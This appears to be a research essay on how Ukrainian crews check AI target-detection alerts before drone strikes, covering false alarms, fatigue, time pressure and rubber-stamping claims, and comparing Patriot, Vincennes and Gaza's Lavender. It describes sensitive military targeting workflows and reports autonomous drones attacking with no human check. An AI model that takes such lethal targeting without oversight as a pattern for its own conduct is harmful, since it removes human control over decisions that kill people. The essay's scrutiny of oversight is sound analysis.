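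Schuler's own analysis of 22 studies supports the first half of this. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of correct alarms, people followed alarms blindly about 7 points more often and checked them about 5 points less often. Blind following became more common than checking when about 70% of alarms were correct, but the figures for checking come from only three publications, so the true threshold could easily be different. If this pattern holds, officers in both invented sectors would check more alerts than they followed blindly, and a better model might lead the officer in the busy sector to accept most alerts without checking.

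Some people also respond the same way to every alarm, which average response rates don't show. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues, just under 10% of participants responded to every alarm or to none. These participants tended to ignore a system that was right 25% of the time and respond to every alarm from one that was right 75% of the time. If the only duty officer handling alerts in a command post had such a habit, it could affect every strike on that shift.

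Some false alarms may also do more damage than others. In a driving simulator study, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee compared random collision warnings that made no sense to the driver with unwanted warnings in situations that the system classified as dangerous but the driver didn't. The two kinds affected trust and compliance differently. An alert on a burnt-out tank resembles the second kind, because the analyst can see why the software made it, while a box around bare soil resembles the first. A unit that only counted its false alerts would miss this difference.

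### When targets are rare

People searching images, such as X-rays of luggage, tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They come to expect nothing and stop searching sooner. Researchers disagree about how much of this effect comes from failing to see the target, since some misses may be hasty keypresses that searchers would correct if they could. An analyst who can rewind the video can correct a mistake, but only if something makes him suspect one.

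Detection software changes how often analysts see a target, depending on which clips they watch. On the quiet sector, 1 clip in 100 shows a vehicle. Among flagged clips, the share rises to about 1 in 8, so an analyst who looks only at those should find it easier to stay alert to real vehicles. Only about 1 unflagged clip in 315 shows a vehicle, so searching those clips for the software's misses is harder and duller than the analyst's task was before the software arrived. The vehicles it missed are also likely to be the hardest to see.

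Most of the experiments on false alarms provide little evidence about this, because their targets were common. Targets appeared in half the trials of both the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues and the image search by Wiczorek and colleagues.

### Alert fatigue in Ukrainian units

Nobody appears to have published a Ukrainian account of alert fatigue in Vezha. Public sources contain no complaints from analysts about too many false detections or repeated alerts for the same vehicle, and no reports of crews muting alerts. They also don't show whether a unit can adjust the software's cut-off for displaying a detection. The Azov pilots have a separate setting for choosing which types of target take priority, which might spare them some unwanted boxes.

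This lack of complaints is weak evidence that the alerts are good. Soldiers have reason not to tell Russia what fools their software, and journalists have mostly asked about drones that attack, not about analysts' screens. The closest complaints are Kateryna Bondar's report that the military found false positives too common to allow autonomous attacks, and Heorhii Volkov's warning about puddles and trees.

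In Ukraine's air defence, a false alarm can mean losing a drone. A drone crew commander said that operators of interceptor drones sometimes have to blow them up in mid-air after reacting to the noise of a motorcycle or moped, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian operators are wasting interceptor drones on motorcyclists*. His complaint wasn't about video alerts. An analyst who dismisses a false Vezha alert loses only a few seconds, so perhaps nobody counts the lost time.

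The time spent checking alerts can add up. Suppose the invented detector judges one clip a minute from each of an officer's thirty feeds on the quiet sector. In an hour it would examine 1,800 clips and raise about 13 correct alerts and 89 false ones. Spending ten seconds on each alert would take 17 minutes of every hour. Real software examines video much more often than once a minute, so it could produce as many false alerts even with a far lower error rate per image.

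The load could also grow as the system expands. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has described work to let Vezha carry thousands of live broadcasts at once and to help Avengers detect enemies that are camouflaged or hidden in dense woods. Hidden vehicles are harder to distinguish from their surroundings, so finding more of them may mean accepting more false alerts, unless the model improves enough to compensate.

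Duplicate alerts are probably another burden, because neighbouring units' cameras overlap and one truck could set off alerts on several feeds. Legalov and Baryshnikov (2026), in *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие*, an article for the Russian-language outlet Current Time, report that Delta has a tool called Target Hub that distributes targets among neighbouring units and helps them avoid needless repeat strikes. They don't say whether it also merges repeated alerts before an analyst sees them. In the same article, the American military expert Rob Lee praises Delta for letting users see target marks without watching the drone video separately. This saves users a lot of tiring work, but it also means fewer people watch the video and could catch a tired analyst's mistake.

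### Tired people and tireless software

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in its 2024 release on Avengers that the platform reduces the risk of errors due to fatigue. This is plausible for missed targets, because people who watch drone video for hours miss things and software doesn't tire. The ministry doesn't say whether or how it measured the reduction.

Alerts don't stop people in the command post from getting tired. Military drone missions are often monotonous, and operators become tired, bored and easily distracted, according to Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*. They cite a simulation in which people got worse at detecting threat warnings during a session of just over half an hour, so a tired person may miss information even when it is presented as an alert. They also describe an argument by the psychologist Joel Warm and colleagues that automation itself makes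 lapses more likely, because it turns active controllers into supervisors.

A tired officer watching many video feeds might overlook a truck. Detection software makes that less likely, but he may accept a false alert, or dismiss a correct one because the last ten were puddles. Whether he makes fewer errors in total depends on the false-alarm rate and how busy he is. His errors may also become more dangerous, since an overlooked truck escapes, while attacking a puddle wastes a drone and attacking a Ukrainian vehicle could kill people on his own side.

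The remaining misses would also be less random. Tired people overlook different things, so one officer may spot a vehicle that another watching the same stream misses. If the model can't recognise a truck under a particular type of net, it is likely to fail on every feed where that type of net appears, and every officer who waits for an alert will miss the truck too.

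## How does time pressure affect checking?

A tired officer could catch many of his own mistakes by spending another minute on each alert, but Ukrainian crews often don't have, or believe they don't have, the extra time.

### Where the hurry comes from

Some of the time pressure comes from the target's movement. A soldier running at 3 metres a second covers 100 metres in about half a minute, which may be enough to reach the trees, and a truck at 40 km/h travels more than a kilometre in two minutes. Other targets stay in place. The Russian howitzer on the First Separate Assault Regiment's map already had a history of attacks, so a crew sent to it later could probably have spent another minute checking it.

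The attack drone's small battery also limits the time for checking. Khartiia's attack drone needed about 12 minutes to reach its target, at an assumed speed of 100 km/h. If the battery lasts 15 minutes, the pilot has three left to find the object, examine it and dive. A pilot who decides that the truck is a decoy must find another target in that time or probably lose the drone for nothing, which gives the pilot a reason to keep believing the truck is real.

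Jamming may cut off the pilot's video sooner. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia placed its jammers along the front line, not just near likely targets, so crews struggled to keep a connection from launch. A pilot who expects to lose the video has good reason to lock on early, but an early lock leaves more time for the lock to fail before impact. The institute describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

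The pilot can't always lock on early. In recent Ukrainian trials, each FPV drone had to pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. If the software first boxes the vehicle at 500 metres and the drone is flying at 100 km/h, the pilot has 18 seconds to decide whether the box is right.

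Checking also endangers the crew, because the longer they transmit while circling a suspicious shape, the more time the Russians have to locate them. Since 2024 an elite Russian drone unit called Rubicon has hunted Ukrainian operators well behind the front. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and another lost most of its vehicles, launch sites and antennas, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Evacuating a wounded soldier now takes 24 to 72 hours, so even a treatable wound can lead to the loss of a limb.

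The same article puts Ukrainian frontline units at 50–60% of their authorised strength, and some at 30%. It doesn't give the length of a shift, but at 50% strength, a command post that planned for four duty officers working six hours each would need two officers to work 12 hours each. The work has also shifted towards drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in September 2026 that they account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*).

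### From twenty minutes to under two

In September 2026 the Financial Times reported how far the time from detection to attack had fallen, and Ukrainian outlets soon published differing versions of its figures. According to ZN.ua's *Війна в Україні стала полігоном для військового штучного інтелекту*, the process could take about 20 minutes early in the full-scale war and now takes under two minutes, or even seconds, "in some cases". InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну* reports only that "individual stages" take under two minutes, so a whole strike could still take 15 minutes.

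The second version is easy to believe, since the ministry's own figure for detecting a piece of equipment is 2.2 seconds. The first can be true only of certain strikes. At 100 km/h a drone covers 3.3 km in two minutes, so an attack drone launched after the alert can't reach a more distant target in that time, even with no checking. A strike that fast needs a drone already in the air nearby or artillery ready to fire. A strike within seconds probably comes from the drone that found the target.

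ZN.ua's main example, the Saker Scout drone from Twist Robotics, works this way. It recognises dozens of categories of military equipment and estimates how likely each identification is to be right. Before launch, a person sets its priority targets and the area where it may operate, and the drone can then search and attack by itself. It can't tell Ukrainian vehicles from Russian ones, so the operator has to decide before any detection that the area is free of Ukrainian troops and civilians. The design includes no human check between detection and attack, so a short gap between the two isn't evidence that someone rushed a check.

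A fall from 20 minutes to two could therefore come from better-placed drones, faster messages, less human examination or a mix of these. Separating these causes would require a record of when each alert appeared, when a person first looked at it, when that person accepted it and when the drone launched. The Cipher Brief credits cheap drones and AI with cutting the time from "days to minutes", which must start from a different baseline.

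The Financial Times also reported that AI-assisted strikes rose tenfold in 2026. That claim comes from the Ministry of Defence and Brave1, which were counting strikes by AI-guided drones, according to Defense Daily. The word "guided" suggests terminal guidance, where a person may have found the target without software. The figure doesn't measure how many strikes began with an alert, and a tenfold rise could start from a small number.

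A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet attack drones against targets inside Russia in about three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting, so at least 5,000 launches were AI-guided. Ukraine logged 819,737 confirmed drone strikes of all kinds in 2025, according to Resilience Media, or about 205,000 in an average quarter. Even if all 10,000 Hornets had hit, they would equal only about 5% of that quarterly figure.

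### Points for filmed hits

Those 819,737 strikes count as confirmed because units sent in video of them through a digital system called Army of Drones. Ukraine also rewards results with points that units can spend on equipment. BBC News reported in July 2025 that a destroyed tank was worth 40 points and a damaged one 20, and that staff in Kyiv examined each video.

This makes footage of a hit valuable, but some useful work leaves nothing to film. Yaroslav Filimonov, who heads the electronic warfare company Kvertus, told Army Technology that successful jamming doesn't always leave obvious visual proof. He denied that the scheme is biased against jamming units, but thought it could standardise how they prove their effects. An analyst who correctly dismisses a false alert has the same difficulty proving their work, because no strike takes place.

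The points could make crews hasty when a target is worth a lot, as an invented example suggests. Suppose that 60% of alerts are right, every drone sent to a real target hits it, and each drone used is equivalent to losing 2 points. Checking catches every false alert, but one real target in five escapes during the check. For alerts that seem to show a 40-point tank, attacking at once earns an average of 22 points per alert after subtracting the drones used, and checking first earns about 18. For a target worth 6 points, attacking at once earns 1.6 and checking first earns 1.9. A unit trying to earn the most points would therefore attack apparent tanks at once and check low-value targets first, and four in ten of the drones it sent without checking would go to something that wasn't a target.

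In this example, the only penalty for striking a false target is a lost drone. That is about right if the target is a puddle, but far too light if it is a Ukrainian vehicle. Restraint against hitting a Ukrainian vehicle therefore has to come from outside the scheme, from the law or from the crew's fear of killing its own side.

The need for video proof may also improve checking. It gives a unit a reason to keep a second drone over the target, and if that drone arrives before the strike, its crew can inspect the target as well as record the explosion. Reviewers in Kyiv can also refuse points for a hit on an obvious wreck, which should discourage crews from attacking one. This doesn't seem to have always worked. In the BBC's report, a soldier complained that units sometimes hit vehicles already out of action to earn more points.

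None of these accounts mentions extra points for AI-guided hits. If such hits earned no more than others, crews would still have reason to use guidance when it improves their chance of a hit, but the points would give them no added reason to accept the software's suggestions about what to attack. The scheme also rewards evacuating a wounded soldier by robot, which can be worth more than destroying a tank, according to the Ukrainian television channel 2+2.

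### Deadlines and second tasks in the laboratory

Kahn and colleagues, who tested the West Point cadets, worried that the need to decide faster could lead officers to hand decisions to AI even when they know that it introduces errors. In their results, the cadets followed wrong advice less than civilians did, but they were tested in far calmer conditions than those in a Ukrainian command post.

Rice and Keller (2009), in *Automation Reliance Under Time Pressure*, varied the deadline and found that people relied more on an automated aid when they had less time. That can be sensible if the aid is usually right and the deadline is so short that a person would do little better than guessing.

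Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked people to search X-ray images of luggage, with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone, and others had an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and halving the time made decisions worse whether or not people had an aid. In the second, people inspected the image before receiving the advice, and the shorter deadline worsened decisions only for those without an aid.

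A Vezha alert also usually appears before the analyst has spotted the target, so if the luggage-screening results apply here, it won't protect the analyst from the effects of haste. A pilot who spots a truck before the detection box appears may be better off. In both experiments, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone, so the hurried human added little. Whether the same holds for drone video depends on how well the model performs at the front.

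Other tasks can leave an analyst as little time for checking as a deadline does. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 40 people use a flight simulator in two experiments. In the first, participants steered and managed fuel while also looking for engine faults that an automated monitoring system missed. They caught 33% of those faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants caught nearly all of the faults whether the system's reliability was constant or variable.

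The same people could presumably have caught the faults in the first experiment if they had looked. A duty officer with three headsets works under similar conditions all day. If the software has been steady for a month, his situation resembles the half of that experiment with the worse results.

Those participants had stopped looking for what the machine missed. In Manzey's simulated chemical plant, a more demanding second task made people start ignoring alarms again, including correct ones. A busy Ukrainian officer could make both mistakes in the same hour, letting an alert wait while he talks on the radio and assuming that the feeds without alerts are empty. He may also accept a false alert, the mistake people usually fear from time pressure, when he finally gets to it and wants to be rid of it.

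### One minute for a Tornado, under four for an airliner

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. Both men on board died. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's own. The crew checked for the coded radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft and got none.

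The British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about one minute to decide. Patriot crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had little practice at recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have served as a check, but it might have killed the crew if the missile had been real. Ten days after this incident, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

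On 3 July 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. According to the US Navy's investigation, the Aegis combat system displayed accurate data, including the aircraft's rising altitude, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led people to misread the data. Kahn and colleagues present this as a crew rejecting a correct machine identification, but by the Navy's account Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner.

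In 2003 the Patriot crew trusted a wrong classification, and in 1988 the Vincennes crew misread correct data. Both crews were frightened and had little time, believed that something was coming to kill them, and fired. This pressure may push people towards shooting more than it pushes them towards or away from trusting the software. Two disasters can't establish a rule, though, and accident reports leave out the crews who waited and were right.

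In a Ukrainian crew under threat, it would rarely be possible to tell a desire to shoot from too much trust in the software, because either would lead the crew to accept an alert about a possible target. The difference would appear when the software gives a reason to hold back, such as the orange frame in the regiment's bunker. A crew with ordinary automation bias would heed that frame, but the crew of the Vincennes might not have.

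### The time that an early alert gives back

The first argument for speed is survival. In an Associated Press interview quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), a Ukrainian speaker says that Ukraine has to decide faster than its enemy and that AI is "about our survival". If an analyst spends another minute studying a howitzer that fires two shells a minute, it will fire two more. The analyst owes as much caution to the people under those shells as to the people in the picture.

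The argument for acting without human approval is even stronger in air defence. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone that can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The article argues that when many drones arrive at once, requiring approval could lead to more deaths, including among civilians, than letting a supervised system fire under preset rules. This argument doesn't apply to an alert about a parked truck, because attacks on vehicles or people on the ground are seldom that urgent, and a mistaken one can kill someone who posed no threat.

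Early detection can also give analysts time for a check they could not have made before. Suppose a truck will be visible for five minutes and an attack drone needs 90 seconds to reach it. An analyst who finds the truck unaided after three minutes has 30 seconds to check it before the drone must leave. If software flags the truck in two seconds, the analyst has almost three and a half minutes, about seven times as long, which is enough to ask the reconnaissance crew for another pass.

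A unit can do better by launching at once and checking the target during the flight. Khartiia's 12-minute flight would have given the crew plenty of time to study the vehicle, if the reconnaissance drone kept its camera on it and someone could still call off the attack. A quick launch doesn't commit the crew to an attack until the drone dives or locks onto the target, so the three drones that left within minutes of a red frame appearing in the regiment's bunker were not necessarily launched too hastily.

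Units can use the minutes AI saves to strike sooner or handle more alerts instead of spending them on checking, and a short-staffed command post has good reason to do both. According to 2+2's summary, the Financial Times columnist Gillian Tett sees the value of AI mainly in shortening the time between detecting an object and making a decision. Most of the checks that could stop a wrong strike take place during that time.

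Moving operators out of danger would relieve some of the pressure without slowing the strike. According to The Cipher Brief, Fedorov has said that Ukraine needs to get its drone operators off the battlefield, and the near-term aim is to let them fly from anywhere in the country. A pilot in a distant city wouldn't have to worry that circling once more might lead to a Russian drone strike on his position. He would still have to deal with limited battery life, jamming and a running soldier, and his video would have further to travel.

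## How often are alerts checked before a strike?

Outsiders can't tell how often Ukrainian crews check alerts before striking. The Ministry of Defence, academic researchers and the Ukrainian-language press appear to have published no count of the alerts that people reviewed, rejected or acted on. The ministry may not have such a count. In June 2026 LB.ua asked Danylo Tsvyok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, how he would measure what AI contributes, and he said the centre was still working that out with the units. He wanted faster and more accurate strikes, and 50,000 Russian soldiers eliminated a month. A fast, direct hit on a decoy would look like progress in both speed and accuracy.

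The most useful statistic would be a breakdown of the strikes that began with an alert, by whether someone only glanced at the marked frame, looked more closely, got confirmation from an independent source, or saw the target clearly on approach. The share of alerts that people review can mislead. Suppose an officer gets 1,000 alerts, zooms in on the 800 that look doubtful, dismisses them all, and passes the other 200 to strike crews after a glance. He has looked closely at 80% of the alerts but at none of the targets that crews then attack. That could be sensible if the 200 were tanks in open fields, so a good breakdown would also include how clear the picture was.

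James Andreasen's account for the Modern War Institute comes closest to an answer, though it gives no figures. He describes a workflow in which a person classifies each detection before it reaches the Delta map. If units follow it, someone has at least glanced at the detection behind nearly every strike that begins with a Vezha alert. His account doesn't establish how long that person looked, and it doesn't cover detection boxes on a pilot's own screen.

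### Detections per week and hits per day

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence publishes large totals, but dividing one by another doesn't show how often crews check alerts. In 2024, Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. In June 2026, troops logged 200,218 drone strikes, or more than 6,600 a day, according to the ministry's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. That is about 46,000 strikes a week, nearly four times the weekly number of detections in 2024.

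This ratio can't be used to estimate how often crews check alerts. The two figures are almost two years apart, and hits have multiplied since then. In August 2025 the defence minister put them at just over 2,000 a day, according to Janes. The hits also include soldiers, shelters and Russian drones shot down, while the detections covered only vehicles and equipment. Crews find many targets without software, several drones may hit the same vehicle, and many alerts presumably lead to no strike.

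The word "verified" is also confusing because it can refer to checks made after a strike, too late to protect a wrongly chosen target. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reports that Delta verified more than 130,000 destroyed and damaged targets in two months. Censor.NET's *Defense forces have neutralized more than 260,000 Russian drones* (2026) uses the word in the same way, reporting that a state fund verified soldiers' entries about drones they had already brought down.

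Other ministry figures suggest that alerts play a smaller part in the war than their publicity implies. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, while the August 2026 release implies that the detection system handles only about 3,300. If both figures are right and count streams in the same way, the software examines fewer than one stream in twenty. Such a low share is possible, because *Over 50,000 video streams monthly*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes streams from fixed-wing drones, which are only part of the fleet.

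Troops also add more than 8 million objects to the Delta map every month. Even ten times the 2024 rate of detections would account for only about 6% of them. Most strikes therefore probably begin without a Vezha alert, and the checking rate for all Ukrainian drone strikes could be very different from the rate for strikes that begin with an alert.

### The claim that approval is becoming a formality

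The Cipher Brief makes the best-known argument that Ukrainian approval is turning into rubber-stamping, meaning approval of machine output without a check that could change the decision. Its article accepts that people still validate what Avengers finds, but asks when validation becomes "a fiction" at 12,000 detections a week. It argues that exhausted analysts and commanders can't meaningfully re-evaluate so many recommendations.

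The article infers from the number of targets and the speed of strikes that analysts rubber-stamp alerts. It doesn't describe anyone reviewing an alert in Ukraine, give an approval rate or cite a case in which an analyst approved a wrong detection. Its only examples of rubber-stamping come from other wars, including Gaza. Yet it makes the claim more firmly as it goes on, and concludes that Ukraine provides "empirical evidence" that the loss of human oversight is a systemic reality. Its evidence on exhaustion and staff shortages is much better, but tired people can still examine alerts if they don't receive too many.

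In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a professor of AI, memory and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. He says everyone is happy when a pilot agrees with the AI and is right, but nothing changes when a pilot disagrees and turns out to be right.

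Checking an alert matters a great deal to a Ukrainian driver whose truck the software has marked as Russian. Hoskins's point about the pilot's reward is better supported, since Ukraine's points scheme awards points for filmed hits, not for rejected alerts. That is a reason to expect pilots to defer to the alerts, but he offers no observations of how often they do.

### Do crews have time to look?

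Arithmetic can test the workload argument. At 12,000 detections a week, the whole force received about 71 an hour. Spending 30 seconds on each would take 100 person-hours a week, less than the 168 needed to staff one seat around the clock. If 100 command posts shared the alerts equally, each would get about 17 a day and spend under nine minutes checking them. At five minutes per alert, the entire front would need only six people on watch at any time.

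The figure in The Cipher Brief's article is far too small to make checking alerts impossible, but it is two years old, and the real load could be many times larger.

The 12,000 figure may count vehicles instead of alerts, and one truck can set off several alerts. Andreasen lists duplicate reports among the problems that American units should rehearse. Euromaidan Press says the 70% figure applies to "unique units", which suggests that the ministry sometimes counts each vehicle once. But if the 12,000 already includes repeats, duplicates would add no work beyond that number.

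The count may also leave out false alerts. The ministry described the detections as pieces of enemy equipment, which could mean everything the software marked or only what people confirmed. If people confirmed all 12,000 and only one alert in eight was right, as in the invented example of a quiet sector, analysts would have had 96,000 alerts to look at.

The system has grown since 2024 as well, but nobody has published how much the number of detections has grown. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, from 2026, says the system helps find "thousands" of potential targets a month. The 2024 rate comes to about 52,000 a month, so either the wording is imprecise or the ministry now counts differently.

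The multipliers in this table are invented, to show how much each problem could matter:

| Assumption | Alerts a week | Hours to review them at 30 seconds each | People needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 figure counts every alert | 12,000 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Each vehicle sets off five alerts | 60,000 | 500 | 3 |
| The count left out false alerts, and one alert in eight is right | 96,000 | 800 | 5 |
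| Detections have quadrupled since 2024 | 48,000 | 400 | 2.4 |
| All three together | 1,920,000 | 16,000 | 95 |

In practice, alerts are checked by officers who already have plenty to do, although a military with more than 200,000 Delta users could find 95 people for the work. If 300 command posts shared the load in the bottom row, checking alerts would take about a third of one officer's time at each post, day and night. Many officers would surely start to skimp on the checks.

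In thirty seconds, a person can look at the frame and perhaps rewind a little video. A closer look takes longer and may tie up a drone, but crews need it only for alerts they might act on. Spending two extra minutes on each of the 46,000 weekly hits in June 2026, including the many that involved no alert, would take about 1,500 person-hours a week, or nine people on duty at all times.

However, averages don't show what happens at the busiest moments. Suppose a Russian assault sets off 20 alerts in five minutes, all for one duty officer. At 30 seconds each, he needs ten minutes to check them, so the last alert waits about five minutes, long enough for a truck to get away. To keep up, he has to spend less time on each alert, skip some or ask for help. Most of the alerts may well be right, because the sector is full of Russian vehicles, but Ukrainian vehicles may be moving there too.

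A battalion chief of staff in Khartiia told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds has fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. This is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping than it seems, because three minutes is enough time for a 30-second look, and the figure excludes any time an analyst spent examining an alert before reporting the position.

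The arithmetic weakens the claim that Ukrainian analysts lack the time to examine their alerts, except during an assault or under a much heavier load than the published figure. It doesn't show that they do examine them, because people don't always check even when they can. The students in Skitka's flight simulator had the correct gauges on the same screen and still followed 65% of the wrong instructions.

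### Mistakes on the record

Approving alerts without checking them would matter most if it led crews to strike the wrong people. No public report appears to describe a Ukrainian strike on a wrong target, including Ukrainian troops, in which an alert is known to have played a part. The closest case is one Kateryna Bondar describes, in which software labelled a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, but someone caught the error and nobody died.

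Ukrainian interceptor pilots have sometimes hit their own side's drones, some of which cost up to $300,000, according to 112.ua. In the same article, the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said that he too would struggle to recognise a Switchblade, an American attack drone, at speed if he hadn't studied it. The article attributes these mistakes to pilots failing to recognise the drones and doesn't mention alerts. Because people also misidentify targets without software, a mistaken strike that followed an alert might have happened anyway.

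Some strikes have involved no check. In a 2024 test, a Ukrainian team sent ten quadcopters towards Russian positions near Bakhmut, set to attack whatever they found, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The engineer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi said that nobody could see the drones' video. Crews flew over afterwards and found that the drones had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyi's account is the only evidence for the test. The ministry's rules now prohibit such missions. These strikes wouldn't count towards a checking rate, because nobody received an alert.

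The best-documented possible mistake involves a Russian weapon. In July 2026, a drone with an autonomous targeting system struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, according to OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026). Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators could establish the software's role because they found an Nvidia computer module containing unencrypted object-recognition code in the wreckage.

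An investigator would learn much less about a Vezha alert from the remains of a Ukrainian drone. Avengers runs on the network, so any trace of the alert would be in Delta's records, and the attack drone itself might contain no AI. Survivors would not know that the strike began with an alert.

The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose 2,000 strikes a week begin with an alert and 1% of them are aimed at something that isn't a legitimate target. That would be 20 mistakes a week, or more than 1,000 a year. If most of them hit puddles, wrecks and decoys, perhaps none will be reported in the press. A strike on a Russian soldier who was trying to surrender might appear in the records as an ordinary hit.

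If alerts regularly led crews to kill Ukrainian soldiers, someone would probably have talked about it. Comrades and families would ask what happened, and the Ukrainian press does report friendly fire against drones. The lack of such reports is some evidence that these deaths are not frequent, though a few cases could easily stay hidden in a long war.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

People who say rubber-stamping has already happened usually mean Israel's use of Lavender, a system that helped its military pick out people in Gaza to kill. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, revealed the system through interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender used phone and social data to score people from 1 to 100 and listed as many as 37,000 as suspected militants, according to Fortune (2024). Its reported accuracy was 90%, which would mean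 about 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

An Israeli officer identified as B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human", Common Dreams reports. He mostly checked that the target was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). A year earlier, another Israeli officer had said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", The Conversation notes.

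The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. According to Space War, a spokesman also said that every intelligence target needs approval from an intelligence officer and a field commander.

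*Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) points out that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Elliott, who researches war crimes, thinks the military was describing how the process should work, while the officers were describing how people used it in the first weeks of the war. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that Elliott had trusted anonymous sources too readily and misunderstood targeting procedure. The military's and the officers' accounts could both still be true, because a directive to examine every target doesn't prove that anyone did. Ukraine's rule that a human makes the final decision likewise doesn't prove what crews do in practice.

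Even so, the evidence from Gaza is better than any available for Ukraine, because B. was describing his own reviews and no Ukrainian analyst has publicly said how long they look at an alert. "Reported" would be fairer than The Cipher Brief's "observed", since the officers are anonymous and outsiders can't confirm how typical they were.

Lavender also shows that heavy workloads aren't the only cause of rubber-stamping. At 20 seconds per name, one analyst could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would have taken 100 analysts about a month of 12-hour days, which a large intelligence service could probably have managed. The officers' account suggests that checks were brief because the army had given sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists and didn't require a thorough check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise judges that Israel used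 these tools more for speed than for accuracy. A Ukrainian commander could create the same problem in a quiet sector by telling officers to pass on every alert.

The same 20-second check is far more useful for a vehicle on live video, because the picture is direct evidence of whether the object is a truck. A picture of a man in Gaza couldn't show whether he belonged to Hamas. According to Common Dreams, most of Lavender's errors arose when a phone had passed to someone else, and an analyst who confirmed only that the new owner was male would have caught very few of them. To catch more, the analyst would have had to go back to the raw intelligence.

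The consequences of a mistake differ too. The Israeli officers described strikes on people in their family homes, where a bomb could kill everyone inside even if the target was a militant. A truck near the Ukrainian front is less likely to have civilians around it, but it may be gone in five minutes. The Israeli analysts had less excuse for hurrying, because a name stays on a list.

The contrast is weaker when Ukrainian software marks a person, because the picture may not show which side he is on. It is also weaker after an analyst has published an alert to Delta, because a strike crew that doesn't open the stored image is trusting a list entry.

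## What makes human checks more reliable?

Ordering someone to check every alert achieves little if they accept whatever the software has marked. Researchers have tested ways to make people check more critically and ways to show them fewer bad alerts. The participants were mostly students, online volunteers or radiologists, not drone crews. For most of these measures, no public source shows whether Ukrainian units use them.

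### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

If an analyst has to name an object before the software's label appears, the label can't influence that first judgement.

*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether radiologists are more accurate when they make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-ray images for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags along with the image, and eight had to record their own diagnosis first. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. With so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance.

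Judging first took no measurable extra time (both groups spent about three minutes an image), but the radiologists liked it less. They found the AI useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. They also changed only 70 of their 10,560 first judgements, so they ignored most of the AI's advice, both good and bad.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested a quicker version in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. In one experiment, 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same man, and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of their decisions, compared with 2.1% when the AI's answer was visible from the start. But in another 1.9% they made the same mistake as the AI, so its answer didn't appear. Overall, they agreed with a wrong AI more often than when its answer was visible from the start. Drone analysts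 may also make the same mistakes as the software, such as taking a puddle for a truck.

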